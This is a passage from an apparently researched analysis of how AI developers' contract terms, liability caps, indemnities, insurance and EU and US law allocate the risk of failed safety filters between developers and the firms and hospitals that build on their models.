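Developers make their firmest contractual promises about data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on customers' prompts and outputs. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses, OpenAI promises not to use this material to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. A partner that discovered a breach of either promise could sue or go to arbitration, but it might never discover one.

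Neither company makes a comparable promise that its safety controls work. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing does not break its corporate rules. Under its terms, the contract is the parties' entire understanding about the service, so a salesperson's email about industry-leading safeguards or a failure rate in a system card is probably not a contractual promise unless the contract includes it. A false statement may still break laws against deception.

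OpenAI offers a little more protection by warranting that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. How much this helps a partner depends on how the documentation describes the filters. If it states only that a filter "helps reduce" harmful content, a filter that misses 15% of messages about self-harm may well match that description. If it stated a miss rate of 1%, the partner would have a specific figure to enforce.

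Even so, OpenAI's warranty is unusual. In March 2025, TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology, reported that only 17% of AI vendors' contracts included a warranty of this kind. They also found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims. These figures are for AI vendors in general rather than the few companies that train the largest models.

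The main limits and copyright protections look like this:

| Terms | Usual limit on what a customer can recover | Copyright indemnity | Must the customer keep filters on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business services | What it paid in the previous 12 months | Yes, with no cap | Yes, any relevant ones |
| Anthropic, commercial services | Fees for the previous 12 months | Yes, with no cap | No explicit condition |
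| Google Cloud, generally available Gemini models | Fees for the previous 12 months | Yes | Google expects "responsible AI practices" |
| Google Cloud, preview models | The usual limit or $25,000, whichever is lower | No | Not applicable |

The OpenAI limit comes from the 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary, gives the same twelve months for the company's more recent terms. Google's general limit comes from SaaSGuard (2026), an unofficial site that rates terms of service.

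A partner can easily overlook the terms in the last row of the table. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* list Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as preview offerings. Google Cloud can change or withdraw a preview offering without notice, and no SLA covers it. Unless Google has indicated otherwise in writing, its data-processing terms don't apply and customers should not use the offering for personal data. A hospital that chose one of these models because it scored well on tests could find that the terms rule out using it on patients' notes.

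Under Google's terms, a customer may run its own benchmark tests of Google's services but may not permit a third party to run them. A clinic that wants to hire a specialist to measure the filter's failure rate should ask Google first.

### Who pays when somebody is hurt

Suppose a mental-health firm's chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, responds badly to a message about suicide, the patient comes to harm, and the family sues both the firm and OpenAI. A copyright indemnity would not cover the firm against this claim. Under the 2025 agreement, the firm must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the firm's application, and the liability cap does not apply to indemnities.

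Even if the firm believes that OpenAI's refusal training caused the harm, it can recover only about what it pays OpenAI in a year, say $60,000, unless it proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It might owe millions to the family and OpenAI's lawyers. A court or an arbitrator might read the clauses more narrowly, and the law in some places limits what a company can disclaim, but a small firm should not count on either.

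Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, also without a cap. It covers claims about the data they provide and about uses that break Anthropic's policies, including uses by the customers' own users. If a user tricks a customer's chatbot into helping with a crime, both Anthropic's filter and the customer's have failed, but only the customer has promised to cover the other's costs.

Developers also assign specific kinds of risk to the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions of OpenAI's agents and for supervising them appropriately. The terms also state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI tells clinicians who use its healthcare product to verify the information and not to rely mainly on the model's output when making decisions about a patient.

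The hospital at the end of the chain usually has no contract with the developer. It can claim from the software firm, which can claim from Microsoft or OpenAI, and each contract has its own cap. If the firm has promised the hospital up to $2 million but can recover only $60,000, the firm bears up to $1.94 million itself, and the hospital bears whatever the firm can't pay. A hospital should ask both what the firm promises and what it can recover from its own supplier.

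### When the developer changes or stops the service

OpenAI's standard terms give partners some protection against changes, but that protection suits safety controls poorly. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI will email the customer, which then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. A customer may also leave within five business days of an update that materially weakens the service's security features as a whole.

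A looser self-harm filter might not count under either clause, because it lets the model do more and has nothing to do with passwords or encryption. Even if it did, five business days would be too short for the mental-health firm to finish its 75-hour test, so the firm would have to decide before it knew how much worse the filter was.

Anthropic may suspend a service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits Anthropic from supplying it. It only has to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. A customer on these terms whose product stopped working when Claude Fable 5 became unavailable would have had little chance of compensation. Anthropic may also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, which is less than half the ten weeks the mental-health firm might need to test another model.

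### Copyright protection that depends on a filter

Developers have long been more willing to pay for copyright claims than for failed safety controls. By the end of 2023, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock were offering customers some protection against copyright claims over generated content, and Anthropic had just joined them. This protection generally did not cover users of free versions.

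OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. Microsoft set a similar condition in September 2023, when it announced that its copyright commitment would cover customers who used the guardrails and filters built into its products. The list of required measures can change, so a partner on Azure should check the current version.

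The word "relevant" in OpenAI's clause matters because the violence filter that Imperial College Healthcare altered seems irrelevant to whether a summary copies a textbook. A firm that switched off a filter for copyrighted text would have a much weaker claim. Either customer may have to prove what its settings were at the time, so it should keep a dated record of them.

Other exclusions may affect more customers. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from such a combination. Most software built on a model combines it with other products, so a firm that expects to rely on the indemnity should ask for a narrower exclusion.

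OpenAI also promised in its 2025 agreement not to reduce this protection materially without the customer's written consent. A partner would want a similar promise about safety filters, but the agreement contains none for refusal training or filter thresholds.

### When a warranty is informative

A warranty can be a costly signal of sound safety controls if the payout is the right size. Suppose sound controls fail seriously in 1% of years and weak ones in 10%. A developer offers to pay a partner $10 million after a serious failure, and the partner will pay an extra $0.5 million a year for a model with this warranty. The expected payout is $0.1 million a year with sound controls and $1 million with weak ones, so the developer can expect to profit from the warranty only if its controls are sound.

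The sound developer expects to pay an average of $0.1 million a year under the warranty, so it gains $0.4 million by offering it. The weak developer expects to pay $1 million and would lose $0.5 million. Because only the sound developer offers the warranty, the partner can tell the two apart without testing anything.

If the contract caps liability at $1 million, the developers' expected payouts fall to $0.01 million and $0.1 million. If the partner still pays the same extra $0.5 million, both developers gain from the warranty, so both offer it. The partner then learns nothing from the offer and gets protection worth at most $0.1 million.

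More generally, let $L$ be the payout, $G$ the extra price, and $p$ each developer's yearly chance of failure. The warranty separates the two when

$$p_{\text{sound}} \times L < G < p_{\text{weak}} \times L$$

With these numbers, $L$ must be between $5 million and $50 million. Both developers offer the warranty if $L$ is lower, and neither does if it is higher. For almost any small partner, a cap of one year's fees would be far below this range.

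The calculation assumes that the partner notices every failure and gets paid for it. If the partner notices only one in four, the weak developer's expected cost falls from $1 million to $0.25 million, and it can profitably offer the warranty too. The payout would then have to exceed $20 million to deter it. OpenAI and Anthropic also require arbitration, which is usually private, so other partners may never hear that a developer lost a dispute over a failed control, and its reputation may not suffer.

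The economist Sanford Grossman argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that if sellers can cheaply offer full warranties, buyers should draw an unfavourable conclusion about any seller that doesn't.

An example with three developers shows why. Their yearly chances of failure are 1%, 5% and 10%, and each failure costs a partner $10 million. Without warranties, a partner that can't tell them apart expects to lose about $0.53 million a year and will pay that much less for any of the models. The best developer can remove this discount with a full warranty that costs it only $0.1 million, so it offers one. The partner now expects to lose $0.75 million with either of the others. The middle developer can remove that discount at a cost of $0.5 million, so it offers a warranty too. The partner can then identify the worst developer because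 it is the only one without a warranty.

In Grossman's model, good sellers identify themselves by offering warranties instead of leaving the market, as they do in Akerlof's. Grossman's conditions don't hold very well for AI. A warranty against failed controls is expensive to write and enforce, the two sides may disagree about whether a failure occurred, and the partner's own conduct can cause one. If the conditions did hold, partners should conclude from the standard terms, which include no such warranty, that every developer's controls are weak. Because they don't, the absence of a warranty is only weak evidence about a developer's controls, particularly when its competitors offer none either.

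### The developers' case for caps

Developers have decent reasons not to give every partner a $10 million warranty. Suppose 10,000 partners had one, each with a 1% chance of failure a year. If the failures were independent, the developer could expect about 100 claims a year, costing $1 billion, and could cover them by charging each partner $100,000 a year.

But the partners share a model and often a filter, so one published jailbreak could defeat the controls of all 10,000 at once. In the extreme case, the developer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the remaining year. The average cost would still be $1 billion a year, but few companies could survive paying $100 billion in one year, so partners could not rely on the promise when they needed it most.

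This argument is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic already accept a similar risk for copyright. One court ruling about training data could expose thousands of their customers to the same kind of claim, and neither company caps its indemnity. They may find copyright losses easier to predict, since they know what they trained on and lawyers have valued such claims for decades. They would probably also face the main lawsuits themselves, whatever they had promised customers.

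Misuse that the developer can't control is a better reason to limit liability. A partner can fine-tune away refusal training, loosen a filter or connect an agent to a payment system without telling the developer. A partner with full cover also has less reason to run its own checks (moral hazard). But a developer can address much of this by attaching conditions to the cover. OpenAI's copyright clause excludes customers who switched the filters off and protects the rest, whereas a low cap limits protection for careful customers too.

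Developers can also argue that nobody knows what to charge for a warranty. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests of Anthropic's newest weapons filter, the upper end of the 95% interval for serious bypasses was more than 200 times the lower end, so estimates of a fair price would vary just as widely. The price would also depend on how many people attack each partner's product and how much harm a bypass does, which the tests did not measure.

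All this supports some cap, but not one equal to a year's fees. A firm that pays $60,000 for a model may serve 50,000 patients, and its possible losses depend on the patients rather than the fee. Developers could accept a higher cap for a few named controls, with an overall limit on what they would pay all partners after a single event. The overall limit would address the risk of all partners claiming at once.

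### Warranting conduct instead of outcomes

A partner that can't get a warranty against harm could ask for one about the developer's own conduct. For example, the developer could promise to give 30 days' notice before loosening the self-harm filter in the partner's account, and to pay $250,000 if it doesn't.

Suppose a careful developer breaks this promise in 1% of years and a careless one in 20%. Their expected payouts are $2,500 and $50,000 a year. If the partner pays $20,000 a year more for the promise, only the careful developer gains by making it. The $250,000 payout is one fortieth of the $10 million in the earlier example, but the partner can still tell the two developers apart because they differ more in how often they forget to give notice.

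A promise like this also avoids most of the developers' objections, because attackers cannot cause a breach, the developer can estimate its own error rate, and both sides could check a record of settings to see what happened. The contract would have to exempt the $250,000 from the usual cap, or the mental-health firm would recover no more than $60,000 of it.

The partner can't tell from the promise whether the filter works well, so the promise works best alongside an acceptance test. The same approach suits incident notices, fixed model versions and access to audit reports. OpenAI already agrees to give customers its latest security audit reports once a year on written request, but the agreement describes audits of security controls, not model behavior.

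### How an insurer could back a promise

The software firm that owes a hospital $2 million but can recover only $60,000 from its supplier could use insurance to help cover the difference. An insurer could also make the developer's assurance more credible than a paid auditor could, because the insurer loses money if it overestimates how well the controls work.

Before selling a policy, the insurer would test the controls, or hire someone who can, and then set a price. For a $10 million loss with a 1% chance of happening each year, it would need to charge at least $100,000 a year, plus its costs and profit. For a 10% chance, it would need at least $1 million. A partner that knew the price and the policy's limits and exclusions could infer the insurer's estimate of the risk, but insurers seldom publish what a particular client pays.

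Insurance can also weaken a warranty as a signal, because the developer pays only a premium and the insurer covers the payouts. If the insurer can't distinguish sound controls from weak ones and charges both developers $0.3 million, the one with weak controls can buy the policy, offer the $10 million warranty for an extra $0.5 million and keep $0.2 million. Partners would be paid after a failure, but they couldn't use the warranty beforehand to judge the controls. The insurer would lose about $0.7 million a year on the developer with weak controls, so it has good reason to improve its tests. A deductible, which makes the developer pay the first part of each loss, would restore some of the developer's incentive to prevent failures.

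An insurance policy's exclusions can matter more than the maximum it pays. An insurer might refuse to pay if the partner changed a filter, used a preview model or failed to install a fix. A partner that customises a filter after the insurer has tested it should get written confirmation that the policy still applies.

A developer's customers may also share one insurance limit. If the developer has $10 million of cover for all claims in a year and 1,000 partners suffer equal losses from the same jailbreak, each gets at most $10,000. A certificate that mentions "$10 million of AI insurance" won't show whether the limit is shared, so a partner should ask how many customers share it and whether the policy names the partner as insured.

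### What insurers have offered and excluded

Some insurers sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered it since 2018 under the name aiSure. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI models, launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers claims arising when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a customer-service chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when Armilla assessed it but later only 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

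This insurance resembles a warranty against declining performance, so it suits a partner worried that a good test result will go out of date. It is less useful against a control that was poor from the start, because the insurer measures decline from the original result. Accuracy is also easier to insure than resistance to attack, because a chatbot's accuracy changes fairly gradually, while a published jailbreak can defeat a filter overnight.

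The AI Underwriting Company links insurance to its AIUC-1 standard. An AI agent's test results help an insurer decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. The tests are repeated every quarter, which should make a policy more responsive to changes than one priced from a single assessment. But the company benefits when more businesses adopt its standard, so a partner should ask who bears the loss if the tests are too lenient. A certificate deserves more weight when its issuer has its own money at risk than when it only earns a fee.

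Other insurers have taken steps toward excluding AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

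An insurer may exclude AI only because it can't estimate the risk, or because it fears that one model's failure will bring claims from thousands of clients at once, so an exclusion doesn't show that the insurer thinks AI controls are bad. Developers cite the same difficulties to explain their liability caps. Whatever the reason for an exclusion, a software firm's ordinary liability policy may have covered a harmful chatbot answer last year and exclude it after the next renewal, so the firm should check the wording each time.

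There seems to be no well-documented public case of an insurer paying a claim because an AI developer's safety control failed. The specialised policies are fairly new, and insurers often settle claims privately, so some payments may have gone unreported. Until such cases become public, partners can't tell how narrowly insurers will read the exclusions or how they will decide whether a control failed. Before signing, a hospital that relies on a supplier's policy could ask the insurer to state in writing whether the policy would pay in a realistic case, such as a filter missing a message about suicide after a routine update.

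## Legal duties to inform partners truthfully

The law can help partners that are too small to negotiate their own terms by requiring developers to disclose certain facts to their partners and by punishing developers for making false statements to them. For AI models, the European Union relies mostly on required disclosure, and the United States mostly on punishing false statements.

### What EU law makes developers disclose

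The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information about them to firms that intend to build the models into their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, this information must give the firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer has no such duty to a hospital that only uses the finished product, so the hospital depends on what its software firm passes on.

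The EU AI Act's minimum list of what developers must tell partners, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, licence, architecture and size, the formats it accepts, the tools needed to integrate it, and the data behind it. Nothing on the list mentions safety controls, test results or known failures. It therefore doesn't explicitly require a developer to disclose that its controls miss, for example, 15% of dangerous messages about self-harm, though most people would call that a limitation. Another part of Article 53 requires developers to record their test results for regulators, who receive them only on request.

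A developer could also argue that the duty does not cover filters, because it concerns the "model" and a filter is separate software. This argument would be harder to make about refusal training, which changes the model's weights.

Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which comes with a template called the *Model Documentation Form*. The form specifies who receives each item:

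| Item | EU AI Office | Firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A figure | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Main steps of training, and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash | Yes, where available | No |
| Failure rates of safety controls | No field | No field |

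A developer would presumably describe its refusal training in its account of the main training steps, but downstream firms don't see that account. They don't get the hash either, although a firm with access to attestation could use the hash to check which model it was running.

The Code lets firms ask for more information if they need it to understand limitations that matter for their product, or to comply with the Act. Signatories promise to answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text. A mental-health firm could reasonably ask what share of messages about self-harm the model answers badly, on how many test cases, and in which version. A 14-day wait may be too long for a customer on OpenAI's 2025 business terms, whose right to leave after certain updates lapses in five business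 days.

Signatories also promise to update their documentation when a model changes and to keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. In a dispute, these records could show what the developer had told its partners about a particular version of the model.

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, like Meta, had not signed the Code as of January 2026. All four must still obey the Act, but it contains no 14-day limit. The Act also exempts open-source models with public weights from the documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A firm that downloads a small open model may therefore receive the least information, even though it has to run all the filters and monitoring itself.

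### What a trade secret can cover

The duty to inform downstream firms doesn't override protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. Article 53 doesn't specify whether a failure rate counts as either. A developer has a good reason to withhold the exact design of its filter, since attackers could use it, but a weaker reason to withhold its failure rate.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that suppliers may treat performance figures as sensitive because disclosing them could affect competition. He suggests publishing general facts, sharing more sensitive ones under a non-disclosure agreement, and giving the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. A firm might then learn that an outside examiner had confirmed a miss rate below 2%, without seeing the test questions. Schnurr concedes that the Act's rule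 on suppliers provides no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator or third party instead of the firm. He thinks the parties could agree by contract to use a third party, but using a regulator would need official guidance.

### Suppliers of high-risk systems

The Act requires more when a firm builds a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25*, the firm and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, explicitly added AI models to the supplies covered. The paragraph still doesn't specify what the agreement must contain. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms, but nobody would have to use them.

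Paragraph 2 sets a more specific duty for cases where a firm changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Since the amendment, the original provider's duty to help the firm includes, where relevant, telling it about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it access for testing. Partners have been asking for roughly this. But the provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

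Schnurr would give suppliers under paragraph 4 a similar exemption, unless they knew about the high-risk use and had accepted it. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm about the high-risk system. If a firm used an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft would have to give the firm the information and would have to get some of it from OpenAI.

This spares a firm from having to sign agreements with suppliers it can't identify, but information can get lost at each link. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely leaves undefined what suppliers further up the chain owe each other. His paper is part of a series from CERRE, a research centre that received support or input for the series from members including Microsoft and Apple. CERRE says these companies aren't responsible for the content, though several of his recommendations would narrow such suppliers'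 duties.

None of this helps a partner yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

### Enforcement in Europe

The duties in Article 53 already apply, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to change or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

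The Commission can also fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Act has no equally explicit penalty for misleading a partner, but a firm that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. A mental-health firm that asked the developer about self-harm and got no useful answer could file such a complaint. This would cost much less than a lawsuit, but the firm would get no compensation.

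The Commission does not seem to have publicly fined any developer under these powers so far. The powers are only months old, and the first steps would probably be confidential requests for information, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

### False claims in American law

No general federal rule in the United States requires a developer to tell business customers how often its filters fail. But if the developer volunteers a figure, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against it for deception when the figure is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

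This law can protect organisations as well as individuals. In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools and other venues, for overstating how well they detect weapons. The settlement gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts. Evolv doesn't make language models, but a hospital that relied on a false claim about a model's filter would be in a similar position to these schools.

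A misled hospital cannot sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC enforces it. It also cannot sue under the Lanham Act, the federal false-advertising law. The Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark* (2014) that this law protects competitors and does not cover a business whose supplier misled it into buying an inferior product. A rival developer could sue over a false safety claim that cost it sales.

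State laws vary. In Texas, a business can sue under the deceptive-practices law only if it has less than $25 million in assets. The mental-health firm would probably qualify, but a large hospital would not. The state's attorney general can act regardless of the victim's size, as he did over the rates that Pieces advertised to hospitals. Any partner can also sue for fraud, but it must prove that it relied on the developer's statement and that the developer knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

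A partner might instead claim that the developer was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry some weight here, because American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. Similarly, a developer whose rivals all skip a cheap safety test might still be negligent for skipping it. The EU planned a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

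### California, New York and the FTC inquiry

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the models trained with the most computing power to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The largest developers also must not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

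The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim about a filter for biological weapons could break the law, but a false claim that a filter catches 99% of messages about suicide almost certainly would not. The mental-health firm would have to rely on the ordinary law on deception.

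New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state could sue large developers for false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but a hospital would still need a contract clause to receive its own report.

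In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The inquiry is not an accusation, and it is unclear whether it covers what developers tell business customers.

### Whether penalties make developers truthful or vague

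Suppose a developer would earn $3 million by claiming that its filter misses 1% of dangerous messages when it misses 15%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody can prove the claim false, the penalty must exceed $30 million for lying to lose money on average. A single $1 million fine is far too small. A state might count each repetition of the claim as a separate violation, and lost customers could cost the developer more than the fine, but small penalties will do little to deter lies that are hard to detect.

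A large enough penalty would stop a developer from giving partners a false number about its safeguards, but it wouldn't make the developer disclose the true one. The developer could delete the number and call its safeguards "industry-leading" instead. American courts usually treat such vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, so it carries little legal risk.

Legal duties to be truthful may make even an honest developer more cautious about what it publishes. If its filter misses 5 of 500 test messages, the measured miss rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the developer advertises "a 1% miss rate" and a customer later measures 2%, it could be accused of deception. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it not to publish a rate.

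An honest developer would do better to make a verifiable claim of the kind Brundage and colleagues recommend. A dated count of misses on a published set of messages remains true whatever a later test finds, so it is safer in court than a general boast that includes a number. Penalties could therefore encourage careful developers to describe their tests, as long as enough customers refuse to accept vague praise.

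Kierans and colleagues argue that careful documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could do this for nuclear operators. The analogy is reasonable, but nuclear operators already have to keep extensive records and face inspectors. An AI developer that can choose whether to record a bad result has more reason to worry that the record will be used against it.

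A duty to disclose would make it harder for developers to be vague. If the EU's form had a field for the miss rate on a described set of messages, a developer would have to give a figure, and a false one could bring a penalty. The developer might still choose easy test cases, so the form would also need to require an explanation of how it chose them. The EU's form currently has no such field, and California penalizes false statements only when they concern much larger dangers. The Texas settlement came closer, because it required Pieces to define the rates it advertised or hire an auditor.

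There is little direct evidence on how developers have responded, since SB 53 is less than a year old and the Commission's powers are newer. If only false statements are punished, developers will probably lie less but also volunteer fewer numbers. Partners who don't ask for the numbers would then know less than before about the honest developers and not much more about the others.

### When only the downstream firm has duties

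Lawmakers must also decide who has to make the product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that regulating only the firm that sells the finished product can make the product less safe than no regulation at all. The usual reason to regulate only that firm would be that it knows the users best.

Their model has two companies, a developer and a downstream firm, which act in this order:

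1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.
2. They agree how to divide the revenue, with a share $\delta$ going to the developer.
3. The developer raises the technology's safety from zero to $\beta_0$, or drops out.
4. The downstream firm raises it further to $\beta_1$, or drops out. If either drops out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue is $r\beta_1$, so a safer product earns more. Each company pays a cost that grows with the square of the safety it adds, and their profits are

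$$U_{\text{dev}} = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{firm}} = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how expensive safety is for each. The table takes $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ as 1 and splits the revenue evenly. Laufer and colleagues use the minimum of 0.49 and the pair of minimums in the last row as examples. The row for 0.38 and the profits follow from their formulas.

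| Rule | Safety the developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Firm must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, firm must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer contributes 0.25 to safety because a safer product brings in more revenue. If the firm must reach 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the firm to provide all the safety. The firm accepts this because a tiny profit is better than none. A minimum of 0.49 reduces safety only slightly, but one of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by ignoring it, and safety stays at 0.50.

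Laufer and colleagues prove that in this one-dimensional model, some minimum will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also prove that only a minimum below the unregulated level can backfire. They get similar results numerically when the companies also choose how well the product performs.

The last row shows that rules on both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Without a regulator, the firm would have a reason to break an agreement to do the same. Once the developer had provided 0.5, the firm would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, and the developer would earn 0.125, less than it earned without any agreement. A law that binds both lets each invest without fear that the other will invest too little.

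These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that safety is a single quantity that the regulator can measure and enforce, and that buyers pay more when there is more of it. If buyers can't see how safe a product is, as with many safety controls, the developer has less reason to provide safety and so has less of it to withdraw. In the model, the downstream firm can also make up for anything the developer leaves out. In practice, a firm can add a filter, but it can't easily repeat the developer's refusal training.

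In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, one of the researchers says the model does not measure any existing law. The EU regulates both developers and downstream firms, so it is not a pure example of the risky arrangement. But the duties it gives developers towards those firms mostly concern documents. For a danger such as self-harm, the firm may one day have to meet a real standard while the developer only has to describe its model. A regulator could check for the effect by seeing whether developers' own test results on such dangers get worse after the firms' duties begin.

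### Duties for firms that modify models

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm can only add safety, but real firms can also remove it, for instance when fine-tuning weakens refusal training. Williams and colleagues argue that rules on developers alone could fail because a downstream firm can undo the safety measures the law required. A developer might even set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer to do itself.

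There are serious objections to regulating these firms. Many are small, and compliance costs could drive start-ups out of the market. There are also too many firms for regulators to watch them all, with more than 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by late 2023. A firm may also lack the access it needs to find out what its changes did. Williams and colleagues add that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

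Putting every duty on developers also has drawbacks. A developer responsible for what its partners do may forbid all fine-tuning or store partners' conversations for long periods, though it could do neither effectively with an open model.

Williams and colleagues therefore want to begin with voluntary guidance for both sides and with rules that make developers plan for modifications. The guidance would ask developers to warn firms which changes are risky, provide tests for modified models, and tell a firm if its changes seem to have made the model more dangerous. Governments would meanwhile look for harm caused by modified models. If enough appeared, a firm could get legal duties of its own, but only if it had modified a model that the law already covered and met one of two conditions:

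- It significantly altered the model's safeguards, and did so intentionally or knowingly.
- It had some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer.

Such a firm would have to register with a regulator. It would also have to show either that its changes did not raise the risk too much, perhaps because the developer's safety case still held, or that it had added enough protection to compensate.

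These conditions would spare most small firms, but they may reward firms for not testing their models. A mental-health firm that fine-tunes a model on its own transcripts and never retests it might not know that it had weakened the refusals, and so might have no duties. A more careful firm that tested its model and found the problem would have to register if it released the model anyway. To reduce this difference, a simple rule could require any firm that fine-tunes a covered model to rerun a short safety test supplied by the developer and keep the result. The developer would then have to produce a test that works on modified models, and the firm could no longer claim that it had no way of knowing about the weakened refusals.
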